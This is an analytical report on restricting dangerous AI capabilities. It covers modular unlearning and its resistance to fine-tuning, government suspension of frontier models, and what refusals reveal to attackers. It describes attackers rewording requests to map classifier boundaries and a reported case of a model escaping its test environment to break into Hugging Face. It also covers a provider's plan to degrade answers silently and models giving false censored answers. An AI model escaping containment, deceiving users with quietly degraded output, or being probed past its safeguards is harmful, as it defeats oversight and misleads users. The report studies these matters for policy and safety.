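The original Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The version without the new experts scored 32.4%, and putting them back raised the score to 80.8%. A provider could therefore reserve the version with the experts for approved users and release the one without them. The version without the experts scored 77.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 82.4% for the original.

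Jin and colleagues then gave the models ordinary instruction training. The strongest of the usable unlearning methods had lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology test to 44.1%, but after this training it rebounded to 78.3%. With REX, the score rose only to 42.8%.

That last figure depends on the developer training the full model before deleting the new experts, so that the deletion also removed much of the biology the model had relearned. Someone who downloads the public version can't do this, because it no longer contains those experts. When the researchers trained the reduced model directly, it scored 63.0%, almost exactly its score after the deletion and before the unlearning step (62.9%). That step had apparently hidden some knowledge that was still in the original experts. The training data left out life-science material, so this tested whether knowledge would come back by accident, not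 whether a deliberate attack could recover it.

REX nevertheless shows that a developer can separate out much of a model's dangerous knowledge without retraining the model from scratch, and that the separation can survive at least one kind of instruction training.

Adding a module is easier than proving that the rest of the model lacks the module's abilities. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) froze an existing model and trained a private set of experts that runs only for authorised requests. The private experts never ran in 96 tests without valid authorisation. But this doesn't show what the frozen model can do without them, and it may already have had similar abilities. On one test of using software tools under complicated rules, the private experts made no real difference (14.4% with them and 15.0% without).

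### How long removal lasts

A user who reaches a model through a provider's website can't normally retrain its weights, so GRAM only has to withstand clever questions. Resistance to retraining matters when someone has the weights, because the provider published them or a thief stole them. The main claim for GRAM is that it resists retraining about as well as filtering does, and recent results suggest that filtering isn't a very high standard.

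Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at viral proteins and hardly affected the others. However, further training restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filtering in an earlier study's 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill, which may be harder to get than the money.

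A developer can make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but every 50 steps they used some of those documents to make the model worse at medicine. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after unlearning.

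That is a twentyfold improvement on filtering, although two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The method also makes the model permanently worse at the subject, so a provider would need another model for its approved users.

People can also supply missing knowledge without changing the weights, by pasting it into the conversation. In the comments on a forum post by Roland and colleagues, one reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning or work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that a provider could monitor the material a user supplies, and that making an attacker supply it is at least no worse than having the model know it. This is reasonable, but monitoring brings back the classifiers that removal was meant to improve on, and it doesn't help with open-weight models.

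### Knowledge that doesn't separate

Some dangerous knowledge may be so closely tied to ordinary knowledge that no method can remove one and keep the other. Roland and colleagues list this entanglement among the limits of their approach, and it is only partly visible in their averages. When only the virology module was on, the compute ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp was easy to remove because it looks unlike most other text. The general data still included ordinary code and scientific papers, from which a model can probably learn much of what it needs to predict a paper about computer security.

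The cybersecurity module also learned from research papers on subjects such as cryptography and networking. Deleting the module might barely reduce a model's ability to write exploits, which depends heavily on understanding how programs work. A provider can't put that understanding in a removable module without ruining the model for programmers.

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) also found cybersecurity the hardest subject to restrict. Their method reduces the capacity of selected parts of a model by different amounts for different users. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, every cybersecurity restriction they tried damaged ordinary text prediction more than their limit allowed. The least damaging one went slightly over the limit and didn't lower the model's cybersecurity score on new questions.

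They also found that restrictions which look harmless separately can do damage together. With either the biology restriction or the chemistry restriction alone, the model correctly answered 92 of their questions on neighbouring academic subjects. With both in force, it got three of those 92 wrong. The loss is small, but it means a provider can't predict the side effects of combining restrictions by testing each one alone.

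In biology, the removal works better, but it also lowers scores in nearby subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, yet they accounted for 57–75% of the marks lost when Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology from their models. On one model, Intern-S2, unlearning alone left the score on those ten subjects at 85.8%, while REX reduced it to 68.2%. Its score on all other subjects was about the same with either method. Much of the lost accuracy would therefore affect medical students and nurses, even though the restriction is aimed at people making weapons.

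The antibody question falls in this overlap. Virology papers describe which parts of a virus antibodies recognise, but so do immunology textbooks and articles about vaccines. If the developer labels all of that text as virology, deleting the module also removes a good deal of ordinary medical knowledge. If the developer labels only the virology papers, the core can learn much of the answer from the textbooks and articles.

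## The case against letting providers and governments ration capabilities

Somebody has to decide which abilities are too dangerous for which people, whether a provider removes a module, vets its users or falls back to a weaker model. Some critics don't trust AI companies or governments to make those decisions, at least on the present terms. They include security companies that depend on AI models, US senators, campaign groups from the left and right, and researchers in countries that rely on American technology. The security companies mainly want their analysts to be able to work, and the campaign groups mainly want published rules.

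### Attackers can choose another model

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, argues that attackers don't need to jailbreak American models because they can pick a model that won't refuse. It mentions GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models with far fewer restrictions. Talos adds that when state-sponsored hackers lost access to the leading companies' services, they moved their work to models they ran themselves.

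A restriction achieves less when attackers have a good alternative. As before, let *M* be the strong model's success rate at a dangerous task and *W* the success rate of the weaker model that handles flagged requests. Let *U* be the success rate of the best model without effective safeguards. Even a classifier that never misses can't lower an attacker's success rate by more than

*M* − max(*W*, *U*)

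In Anthropic's Firefox test, *M* was 88.4% and *W* was 8.8%. If no unrestricted model does better than Opus 4.8, fallback can lower the achievable score by up to 79.6 percentage points. If an open-weight model scored a hypothetical 60%, fallback could lower it by at most 28.4 points.

The evidence on *U* is mixed. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, says Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in July. But that refers to overall performance, and a model can be good at programming without being equally good at writing exploits. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, criticises how companies and governments restrict access. But it accepts that closed models still have the deepest exploitation abilities, although the gap on cyber benchmarks has narrowed sharply.

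Skilled attackers have also used closed models when they could. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. With state backing, the group could presumably have run an open-weight model, so it probably saw some advantage in the commercial one. But open-weight models have improved since then.

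The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The critics therefore have a good case against restricting the ability to find flaws, since this withholds little that attackers can't get elsewhere, but a weaker case against restricting the ability to exploit them.

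The value of a seven-month head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. It is worth more for a browser that updates itself than for factory equipment that nobody has patched in years.

### What blocked work costs defenders

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Talos, OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the break-in, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, which delayed its response.

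Talos calls this kind of problem a "safety penalty". After each refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand, which gives an intruder more time. Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model at short notice because running such models is its business, but a hospital or a small manufacturer probably couldn't.

The incident is good evidence that a refusal can come at a critical moment. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Talos doesn't say how long the delay lasted. The incident also gives some support to the case for rationing, because the model that broke in had its guardrails removed and nobody had told it to attack. A defender who gets a model with fewer safeguards takes on some of that risk.

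Verified access would have helped with the refusal, but only for a company that had arranged it beforehand. Even for its lowest tier, Anthropic aims to review applications within two days, which is a long time during a break-in.

Talos wants organisations to control the safeguards themselves. They could run a model on their own hardware or rent capacity from a provider that adds no refusals of its own. They could also use a leading model for most work and have a gateway resend refused requests to a less restricted model they control. This would be Anthropic's fallback in reverse, with the customer choosing the second model.

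A more speculative proposal is for companies in one industry to jointly fund and govern a shared model. Talos acknowledges that the companies would have to agree on a safety policy. They would then be rationing capabilities too, though among themselves.

Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could gain if more organisations followed this advice and ran their own models. But Talos admits that most security teams can't realistically run a leading model in-house, given the cost of the hardware and specialists they would need.

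### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government was involved in access decisions before Fable 5 existed. By early May, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations Mythos Preview (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for testing advanced models. Companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order explicitly does not set up mandatory licensing.

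Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives the fullest account of what followed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the date several times and that the government had not objected.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

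Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic didn't take them down, and at about 5.30 p.m. the administration sent it a letter imposing export controls.

Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad. This directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred every foreign national from using the two models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

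Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic return it to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". These were all US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

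Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close consultation with the government. The classifier raised more false alarms, so the directive kept causing problems for programmers even after it ended.

### The dispute over the weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was its test in which less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, matched the results in the Amazon report. If the comparison is right, the government withdrew a model for something the public could already do with other models.

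Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the report contained. She argued that all AI models need to be able to help defenders with this kind of work. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. Stamos said almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis.

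That last claim is probably too strong, considering how many companies had called the White House. Moussouris and Stamos also work for security companies, which have reason to want capable models to stay available. Still, both had looked at evidence about the bypass, and their conclusions matched Anthropic's test results.

The officials' reply was mostly about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official added that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos.

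On Friday afternoon, officials also couldn't rule out that the same bypass would expose more of the abilities Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for a short pause but a weaker one for an 18-day pause, because Anthropic had told officials on the first day that other models could do the same, and they could have checked that claim quickly. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

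Singling out foreign nationals is harder to defend. If the bypass was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a British bank's security team. The administration presumably used export controls because they were the legal power it had, and the controls affected everyone only because Anthropic couldn't apply them selectively.

### Government approval of OpenAI's customers

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

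The next day OpenAI released its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, even though it had judged that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at attacking systems, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold.

People disagree about whether the government was choosing the customers. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government which partners were participating, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. But according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

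OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official may well be right about the law, since the June order rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the same government force its main rival's best models off the market, and a company in that position might comply with a request it was legally free to refuse. One person familiar with the action against Anthropic called it a "de-facto licensing regime" for this reason.

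### The list of trusted partners

The June order also gave the government a role in choosing who gets early access. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes a clause under which companies would work with the government to select the trusted partners. This could give officials a say in who joins a programme such as Project Glasswing.

In July, the White House had a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, through which government and industry would find and fix software flaws. One source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models, and another expected partners to need explicit government approval. The White House replied that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

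The administration finished the framework for testing models by 1 August but didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using tests that may be classified. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found that even people briefed on the framework had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

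According to the same report, the framework covers only closed models and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. This is partly realistic, because no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it supports the critics' complaint that restrictions fall on the wrong models, because the government reviews models whose providers can monitor and ban users but not models whose providers can't do either.

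The confusion continued into September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. By then, according to Semafor, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act.

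The companies have kept more control than CNBC's sources predicted. OpenAI reviews applications to Daybreak and Anthropic reviews those to its Cyber Verification Program, although Anthropic involves the government in the highest tier. In September, OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and planned to open it to subscribers within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

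### Power over competitors, researchers and other countries

RUSI asks who sets access tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what someone denied access can do about it, but it doesn't object to tiers in themselves. These questions apply to companies as well as governments.

A provider that decides which requests are dangerous can also decide how much help its competitors get. Anthropic's classifiers for AI development and distillation may reduce real risks, but they make it harder for other companies to build rival models. An outsider can't easily tell how much a particular limit was motivated by safety and how much by competition.

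Government tiers can also favour some companies over others. Early access to a model and a reputation as a trusted partner are both commercially valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed its framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has seen the rules can prepare for a review under requirements its competitors have to guess.

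In September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to keep some details secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

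RUSI is more worried that governments will capture the companies. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone, and one already in trouble with the government has little leverage. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. The June suspension may have been retaliation, but the government also limited OpenAI, which had a better relationship with it, so security concerns probably played a part. Because the criteria are unpublished, outsiders may be unable to tell a fair decision from a vindictive one.

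Independent researchers depend on the same decisions, because they can't test a model without access to it. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access companies have given them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US officials had reviewed them. The institute had made more progress than any other tester against Fable 5's launch safeguards, so a long delay could remove a useful check on the companies' claims.

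The June directive showed other countries that the US government could cut off allied users overnight. RUSI expects this to encourage countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, which are often Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

Five Democratic senators made a similar argument in an August letter (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They warned that companies would avoid building American models into important systems if the government could withdraw those models without notice. As evidence, they cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, and Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model. The share price is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy. Hugging Face is a better example, but it switched because of a refusal, not because the government had withdrawn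 a model.

The senators wanted Congress to write the rules for restricting models into law, not to end the restrictions. In the meantime, they asked the administration how a company could get notice of a decision, submit technical evidence and appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. RUSI points to the European Union's AI Act as an alternative because it is a published law that sets out officials' powers to examine models. Anthropic also wants binding rules, applied equally to all leading developers.

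So far, the companies and the White House have agreed to a more limited, voluntary accord, which Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed on 29 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and set deadlines for the controls (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). An auditor could find out whether a company's safeguards work as claimed, but a security team that a company has turned away would still need somewhere to appeal, and a business hoping to become a trusted partner would still need to see the government's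 criteria.

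## Do refusals help attackers, and do the alternatives tell them less?

Wickey Wang, who works in security governance, claims in a June 2026 post republished by Security Boulevard that refusals are a signal showing attackers where to probe. Wang argues that Fable 5 is different because it manages a dangerous capability instead of blocking it.

Attackers can still tell when Fable 5's classifiers have flagged a request, because the system informs users when a weaker model is answering, as Wang's own post mentions. The API reveals slightly more, because its response names the restricted category. Either way, an attacker learns at least as much as from an ordinary refusal.

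Whether the signal is any use to an attacker depends on what they already know. A blocked request could reveal that:

- the provider considers the topic dangerous
- the model has the ability the user asked for
- the classifier caught this particular wording

### What a blocked request reveals

A refusal is weak evidence of what a model can do. Providers train models to refuse by topic, so a model may decline to help with a weapon whether or not it could do so usefully. A classifier that reads only the request allows or blocks it before the model attempts an answer.

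Classifiers that check the answer as the model produces it can reveal more. If the text stops halfway, the user can infer that the model had started writing something restricted. But attackers rarely need this information. Anthropic published Mythos 5's success rates at writing exploits and announced that Fable 5 has the same weights. That is far better evidence of what Fable 5 can do without the classifiers than any refusal.

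The most useful thing an attacker can learn is that the classifier caught a particular wording. They can then reword the request and try again, and each result shows a little more about where the classifier's boundary lies. If the system didn't reveal when the classifier caught a request, they would have to infer it from the quality of each answer.

It's hard to say how much seeing each block speeds up an attack. Pre-release tests of Fable 5 measured how often attackers got through, but didn't compare attackers who could see each block with those who couldn't.

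A provider can make it harder for attackers to learn from refusals by restricting users who repeatedly trigger the safeguards, as Wybitul and Google DeepMind's researchers suggest. If each block carried a 10% chance of suspension, an attacker would lose the account after ten blocks on average. That is a serious obstacle if a new account requires another identity document, but a minor one if it requires only another email address.

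Learning whether a request was blocked also gives an attacker at most one bit of information, since the result is only yes or no. Even a short program contains thousands of bits, so an attacker can't piece together an exploit from refusals. At most, refusals help them find a request that works or decide which ideas to pursue.

### A narrower gate makes each block more informative

Most attackers already know that their topic is dangerous. Someone who asks for ransomware, for example, doesn't need a refusal to learn that it does damage. The exception is a person who has many ideas and can't tell which are dangerous.

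Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that person could learn. Suppose 1% of the ideas are dangerous, and the provider's gate blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

chance that a blocked idea is dangerous = (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × *f*)

The table applies this to 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are dangerous. All the figures are invented.

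| Share of harmless ideas blocked (*f*) | Dangerous ideas blocked | Harmless ideas blocked | Chance that a blocked idea is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 4,950 | About 2% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | About 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 10 | About 91% |

With the broadest gate, a person learns almost nothing from a block. With the 5% gate, they could cut a list of 10,000 ideas to the 590 that were blocked and still have 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. With the narrowest gate, nearly all the blocked ideas are dangerous.

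Reducing false alarms is better for honest users, but it also makes each remaining block more informative to attackers. Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and promised to make the classifiers more precise afterwards. If it succeeds, a block will reveal more about the topic than it did in June.

The calculation probably overstates the danger because it assumes that the gate can recognise a dangerous idea. Real classifiers flag requests that resemble known prohibited ones, but they can't check whether a new idea would work. An attacker therefore mainly learns from a block that the idea sounds like a known dangerous subject, which they probably knew already. Submitting thousands of ideas would also stand out to a provider that stores its traffic.

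How much a refusal helps an attacker also depends on the subject. A hacker can test an exploit by running it, and so learns little from a refusal. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, so a shortlist of dangerous options inferred from refusals would be more useful there. That gives providers a reason to keep their biology classifiers broad, as Anthropic did at launch, even though this blocks a lot of harmless work.

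### How a database can leak a secret by refusing

For more than 40 years, computer scientists have studied what a database reveals when it refuses a query. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet published *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* in 1983, and later researchers worked out when a refusal gives a secret away.

*Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, gives the example of a database that holds medical information about job applicants. It must not reveal that an applicant has cancer, but it may reveal that an applicant doesn't. If the database follows the obvious rule and refuses the question only when the true answer is yes, an employer who knows the rule can treat every refusal as a yes.

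The remedy is to also refuse when the true answer is no. The employer then learns nothing from the refusal, but the system withholds an answer that was harmless in itself. Biskup and Weibert show that a database which can also answer "I don't know" can be kept secure by refusal alone with three kinds of extra refusal, but no fewer. They assume that the user knows which facts are secret and exactly how the system decides.

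Refusals can also leak information when combined with ordinary answers. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov describes a database of three private numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the system answers 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the system refuses because the answer would reveal somebody's number.

The refusal reveals all three numbers. They add up to 15, so the largest must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, the system could safely have answered, because the user still couldn't tell which of the three it was. The system therefore had a reason to refuse only if the largest was exactly 5, which means all three are 5.

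In a second example from the same slides, a later answer makes a refusal more revealing. Each number lies between 0 and 100, and the system must not let anyone narrow any of them down to a range of 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so the user knows that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. The system then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be near 100, so the first two must be between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

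Simulatable auditing, a method from 2005, prevents this. The system decides whether to refuse using only the questions and its earlier answers, not the private data. In the first example, after giving the sum, it would refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because for some possible numbers the answer would reveal a secret. The user could have predicted the refusal and so learns nothing from it. However, the system also refuses many questions that would have been safe to answer.

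*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes another solution, in which the system works out everything each refusal has revealed and accounts for it before answering the next question.

Some of this carries over to AI models. A classifier that reads only the request is a little like a simulatable auditor. It blocks a virology question whether or not the model knows the answer, so the user learns nothing about the model's knowledge. A classifier that reads the answer is more like the system that checks the private numbers first. Providers have good reason to check answers, because a harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous answer, but interrupting an answer can reveal something about what the model knows.

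However, the theory doesn't help with the wording of requests. Biskup and Weibert can assume that the user knows the rule because it has no gaps, so knowing it doesn't help anyone reach a secret. But a classifier has gaps, and attackers probe it to find them. An AI provider must therefore protect the details of its rule as well as the dangerous information, and extra refusals can only partly hide those details.

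### Lying instead of refusing

A database can also protect a secret by giving a false answer. Biskup and Weibert say the main disadvantage of refusal is that the user notices it immediately. A convincing lie avoids that problem. But a system that only refuses never gives a wrong answer, which matters in a hospital, where doctors and nurses rely on the records to choose medication.

Biskup and Bonatti compared refusing with lying in 2001. A system that lies has to keep its answers consistent, which can be difficult. Suppose an applicant has cancer but not AIDS, and the database must protect both diagnoses. A user asks whether the applicant has at least one of the two. The system truthfully answers yes, which doesn't reveal which one. The user then asks about cancer, and the system lies and answers no. When the user asks about AIDS, the system truthfully answers no. The three answers contradict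 each other, so the user knows that the system has lied.

To avoid the contradiction, the system would have to lie in reply to the first question, even though a true answer wouldn't have revealed either diagnosis. A system that lies therefore has to protect combinations of secrets as well as the secrets themselves, while a system that refuses has to turn down some harmless questions. Biskup and Weibert mention a third kind of system that both lies and refuses.

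There are limits to what any of these systems can achieve. In *No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy*, Studer (2020) describes a good system as one that protects every secret, never lies, and changes or withholds an answer only when the truth would give a secret away. It also leaves every secret deniable, meaning that the user can never rule out that it is false. Studer proves that some combinations of properties like these are impossible.

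In the job applicant example, if the system never lies and refuses only when the applicant has cancer, a refusal reveals the diagnosis. To keep the diagnosis deniable, the system has to refuse in other cases too, or lie. Researchers are still looking for ways to give users more answers within these limits (for example, Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*).

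Language models are poorly suited to consistent lying. A database can check a planned answer against all its earlier answers to the user, but a model has no reliable way to do that. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developers train to censor politically sensitive topics, often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong but sometimes answer correctly, which shows they still have the knowledge. Someone questioning such a model has to work out which answers are true, which takes more effort than recognising a refusal.

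### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development

In June 2026 Anthropic tried a hidden limitation, which means lowering the quality of an answer without telling the user. It abandoned the idea within two days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card that described new limits on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The card's examples were systems for a model's main training, infrastructure for spreading training across many computers, and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic later rewrote the passage, but Willison (2026) preserves the original wording.

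In AI development, unlike the other restricted areas, Fable 5 wouldn't fall back to a weaker model. It would answer the request itself, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice. The system card listed three possible methods:

- changing the prompt
- steering vectors, which shift the numbers the model computes internally to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training only a small set of weights

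Anthropic's stated reason was that it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures suggest a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send more traffic than average, so the real share may have been lower.

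### The objections and the reversal

Researchers and developers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made the fullest complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", and wrote that he could no longer trust Fable 5 in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier for AI research, as it had elsewhere.

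Goldman reports other objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the policy's effect on people developing AI for research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while making that model worse for everyone else, which would increase the company's lead. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the leading company would agree not to use its top model for frontier AI research and everyone else could (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

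Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year about changes Anthropic quietly made to Claude Code, its programming tool. They believed the changes had made it worse.

On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests about AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. The next day the company published a revised system card describing the change.

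The reversal addressed the objections to secrecy but not those to the restriction itself. Anthropic still wouldn't let outsiders use its best model for this work, and it told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction. Lambert praised the quick response but thought it didn't fully restore trust.

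### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement to developers, which the same post by Willison reproduces. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so the company could launch quickly with very few false positives.

This shows that at least one provider takes the refusal signal seriously enough to let it affect how it designs a safeguard. The trade-off resembles the one in databases, where a system that refuses openly needs extra refusals to hide a fact. A classifier that refuses openly needs a wider margin so that small changes in wording don't get past it, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

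Hiding the limits might not have worked for long anyway, because Anthropic had described them in its public system card and an AI developer can measure how well a piece of training code runs.

Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and every deliberately limited answer is poor too. The invented 5% lets us compare two customers:

| Customer | Share of requests limited | Chance that a poor answer is a limited one |
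|---|---|---|
| Average customer | 0.03% | About 0.6% |
| AI developer | 30% | About 90% |

The developer would get poor answers about a third of the time and would soon suspect hidden limits, usually correctly. The average customer might suspect them after every poor answer and would nearly always be wrong. So hidden limits would cause a lot of unfounded suspicion among people Anthropic didn't want to restrict, while the organisations it wanted to slow down could detect them fairly easily.

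Hiding the limits would still have made more work for attackers, who would have had to test each answer to find out whether the limits applied, instead of reading a notice. A test could take seconds for a small piece of code but weeks for a chip design.

An honest user could lose those weeks too. They would know to look elsewhere after a refusal, but they may build on a quietly weakened answer. If the classifier wrongly flagged a university's training project, the researchers could spend money on computing before finding out that the advice was bad, and might never learn why.

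It was also difficult to weaken the model without side effects. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company treated as possible signs of distress in the model. Such obvious failures would also have revealed the limits. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase the possible signs of distress.

### What the alternatives reveal

The main alternatives differ in what they reveal to an attacker and to an honest user.

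| Response | What an attacker can learn | What an honest user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The safeguards caught this wording | The request is restricted |
| Safe completion | Which details the policy treats as dangerous | General information, and often that something is missing |
| Announced fallback | The classifier flagged this wording, and sometimes in which category | A weaker model wrote the answer |
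| Hidden limitation | Little without testing the answer | Nothing, so they may rely on a poor answer |
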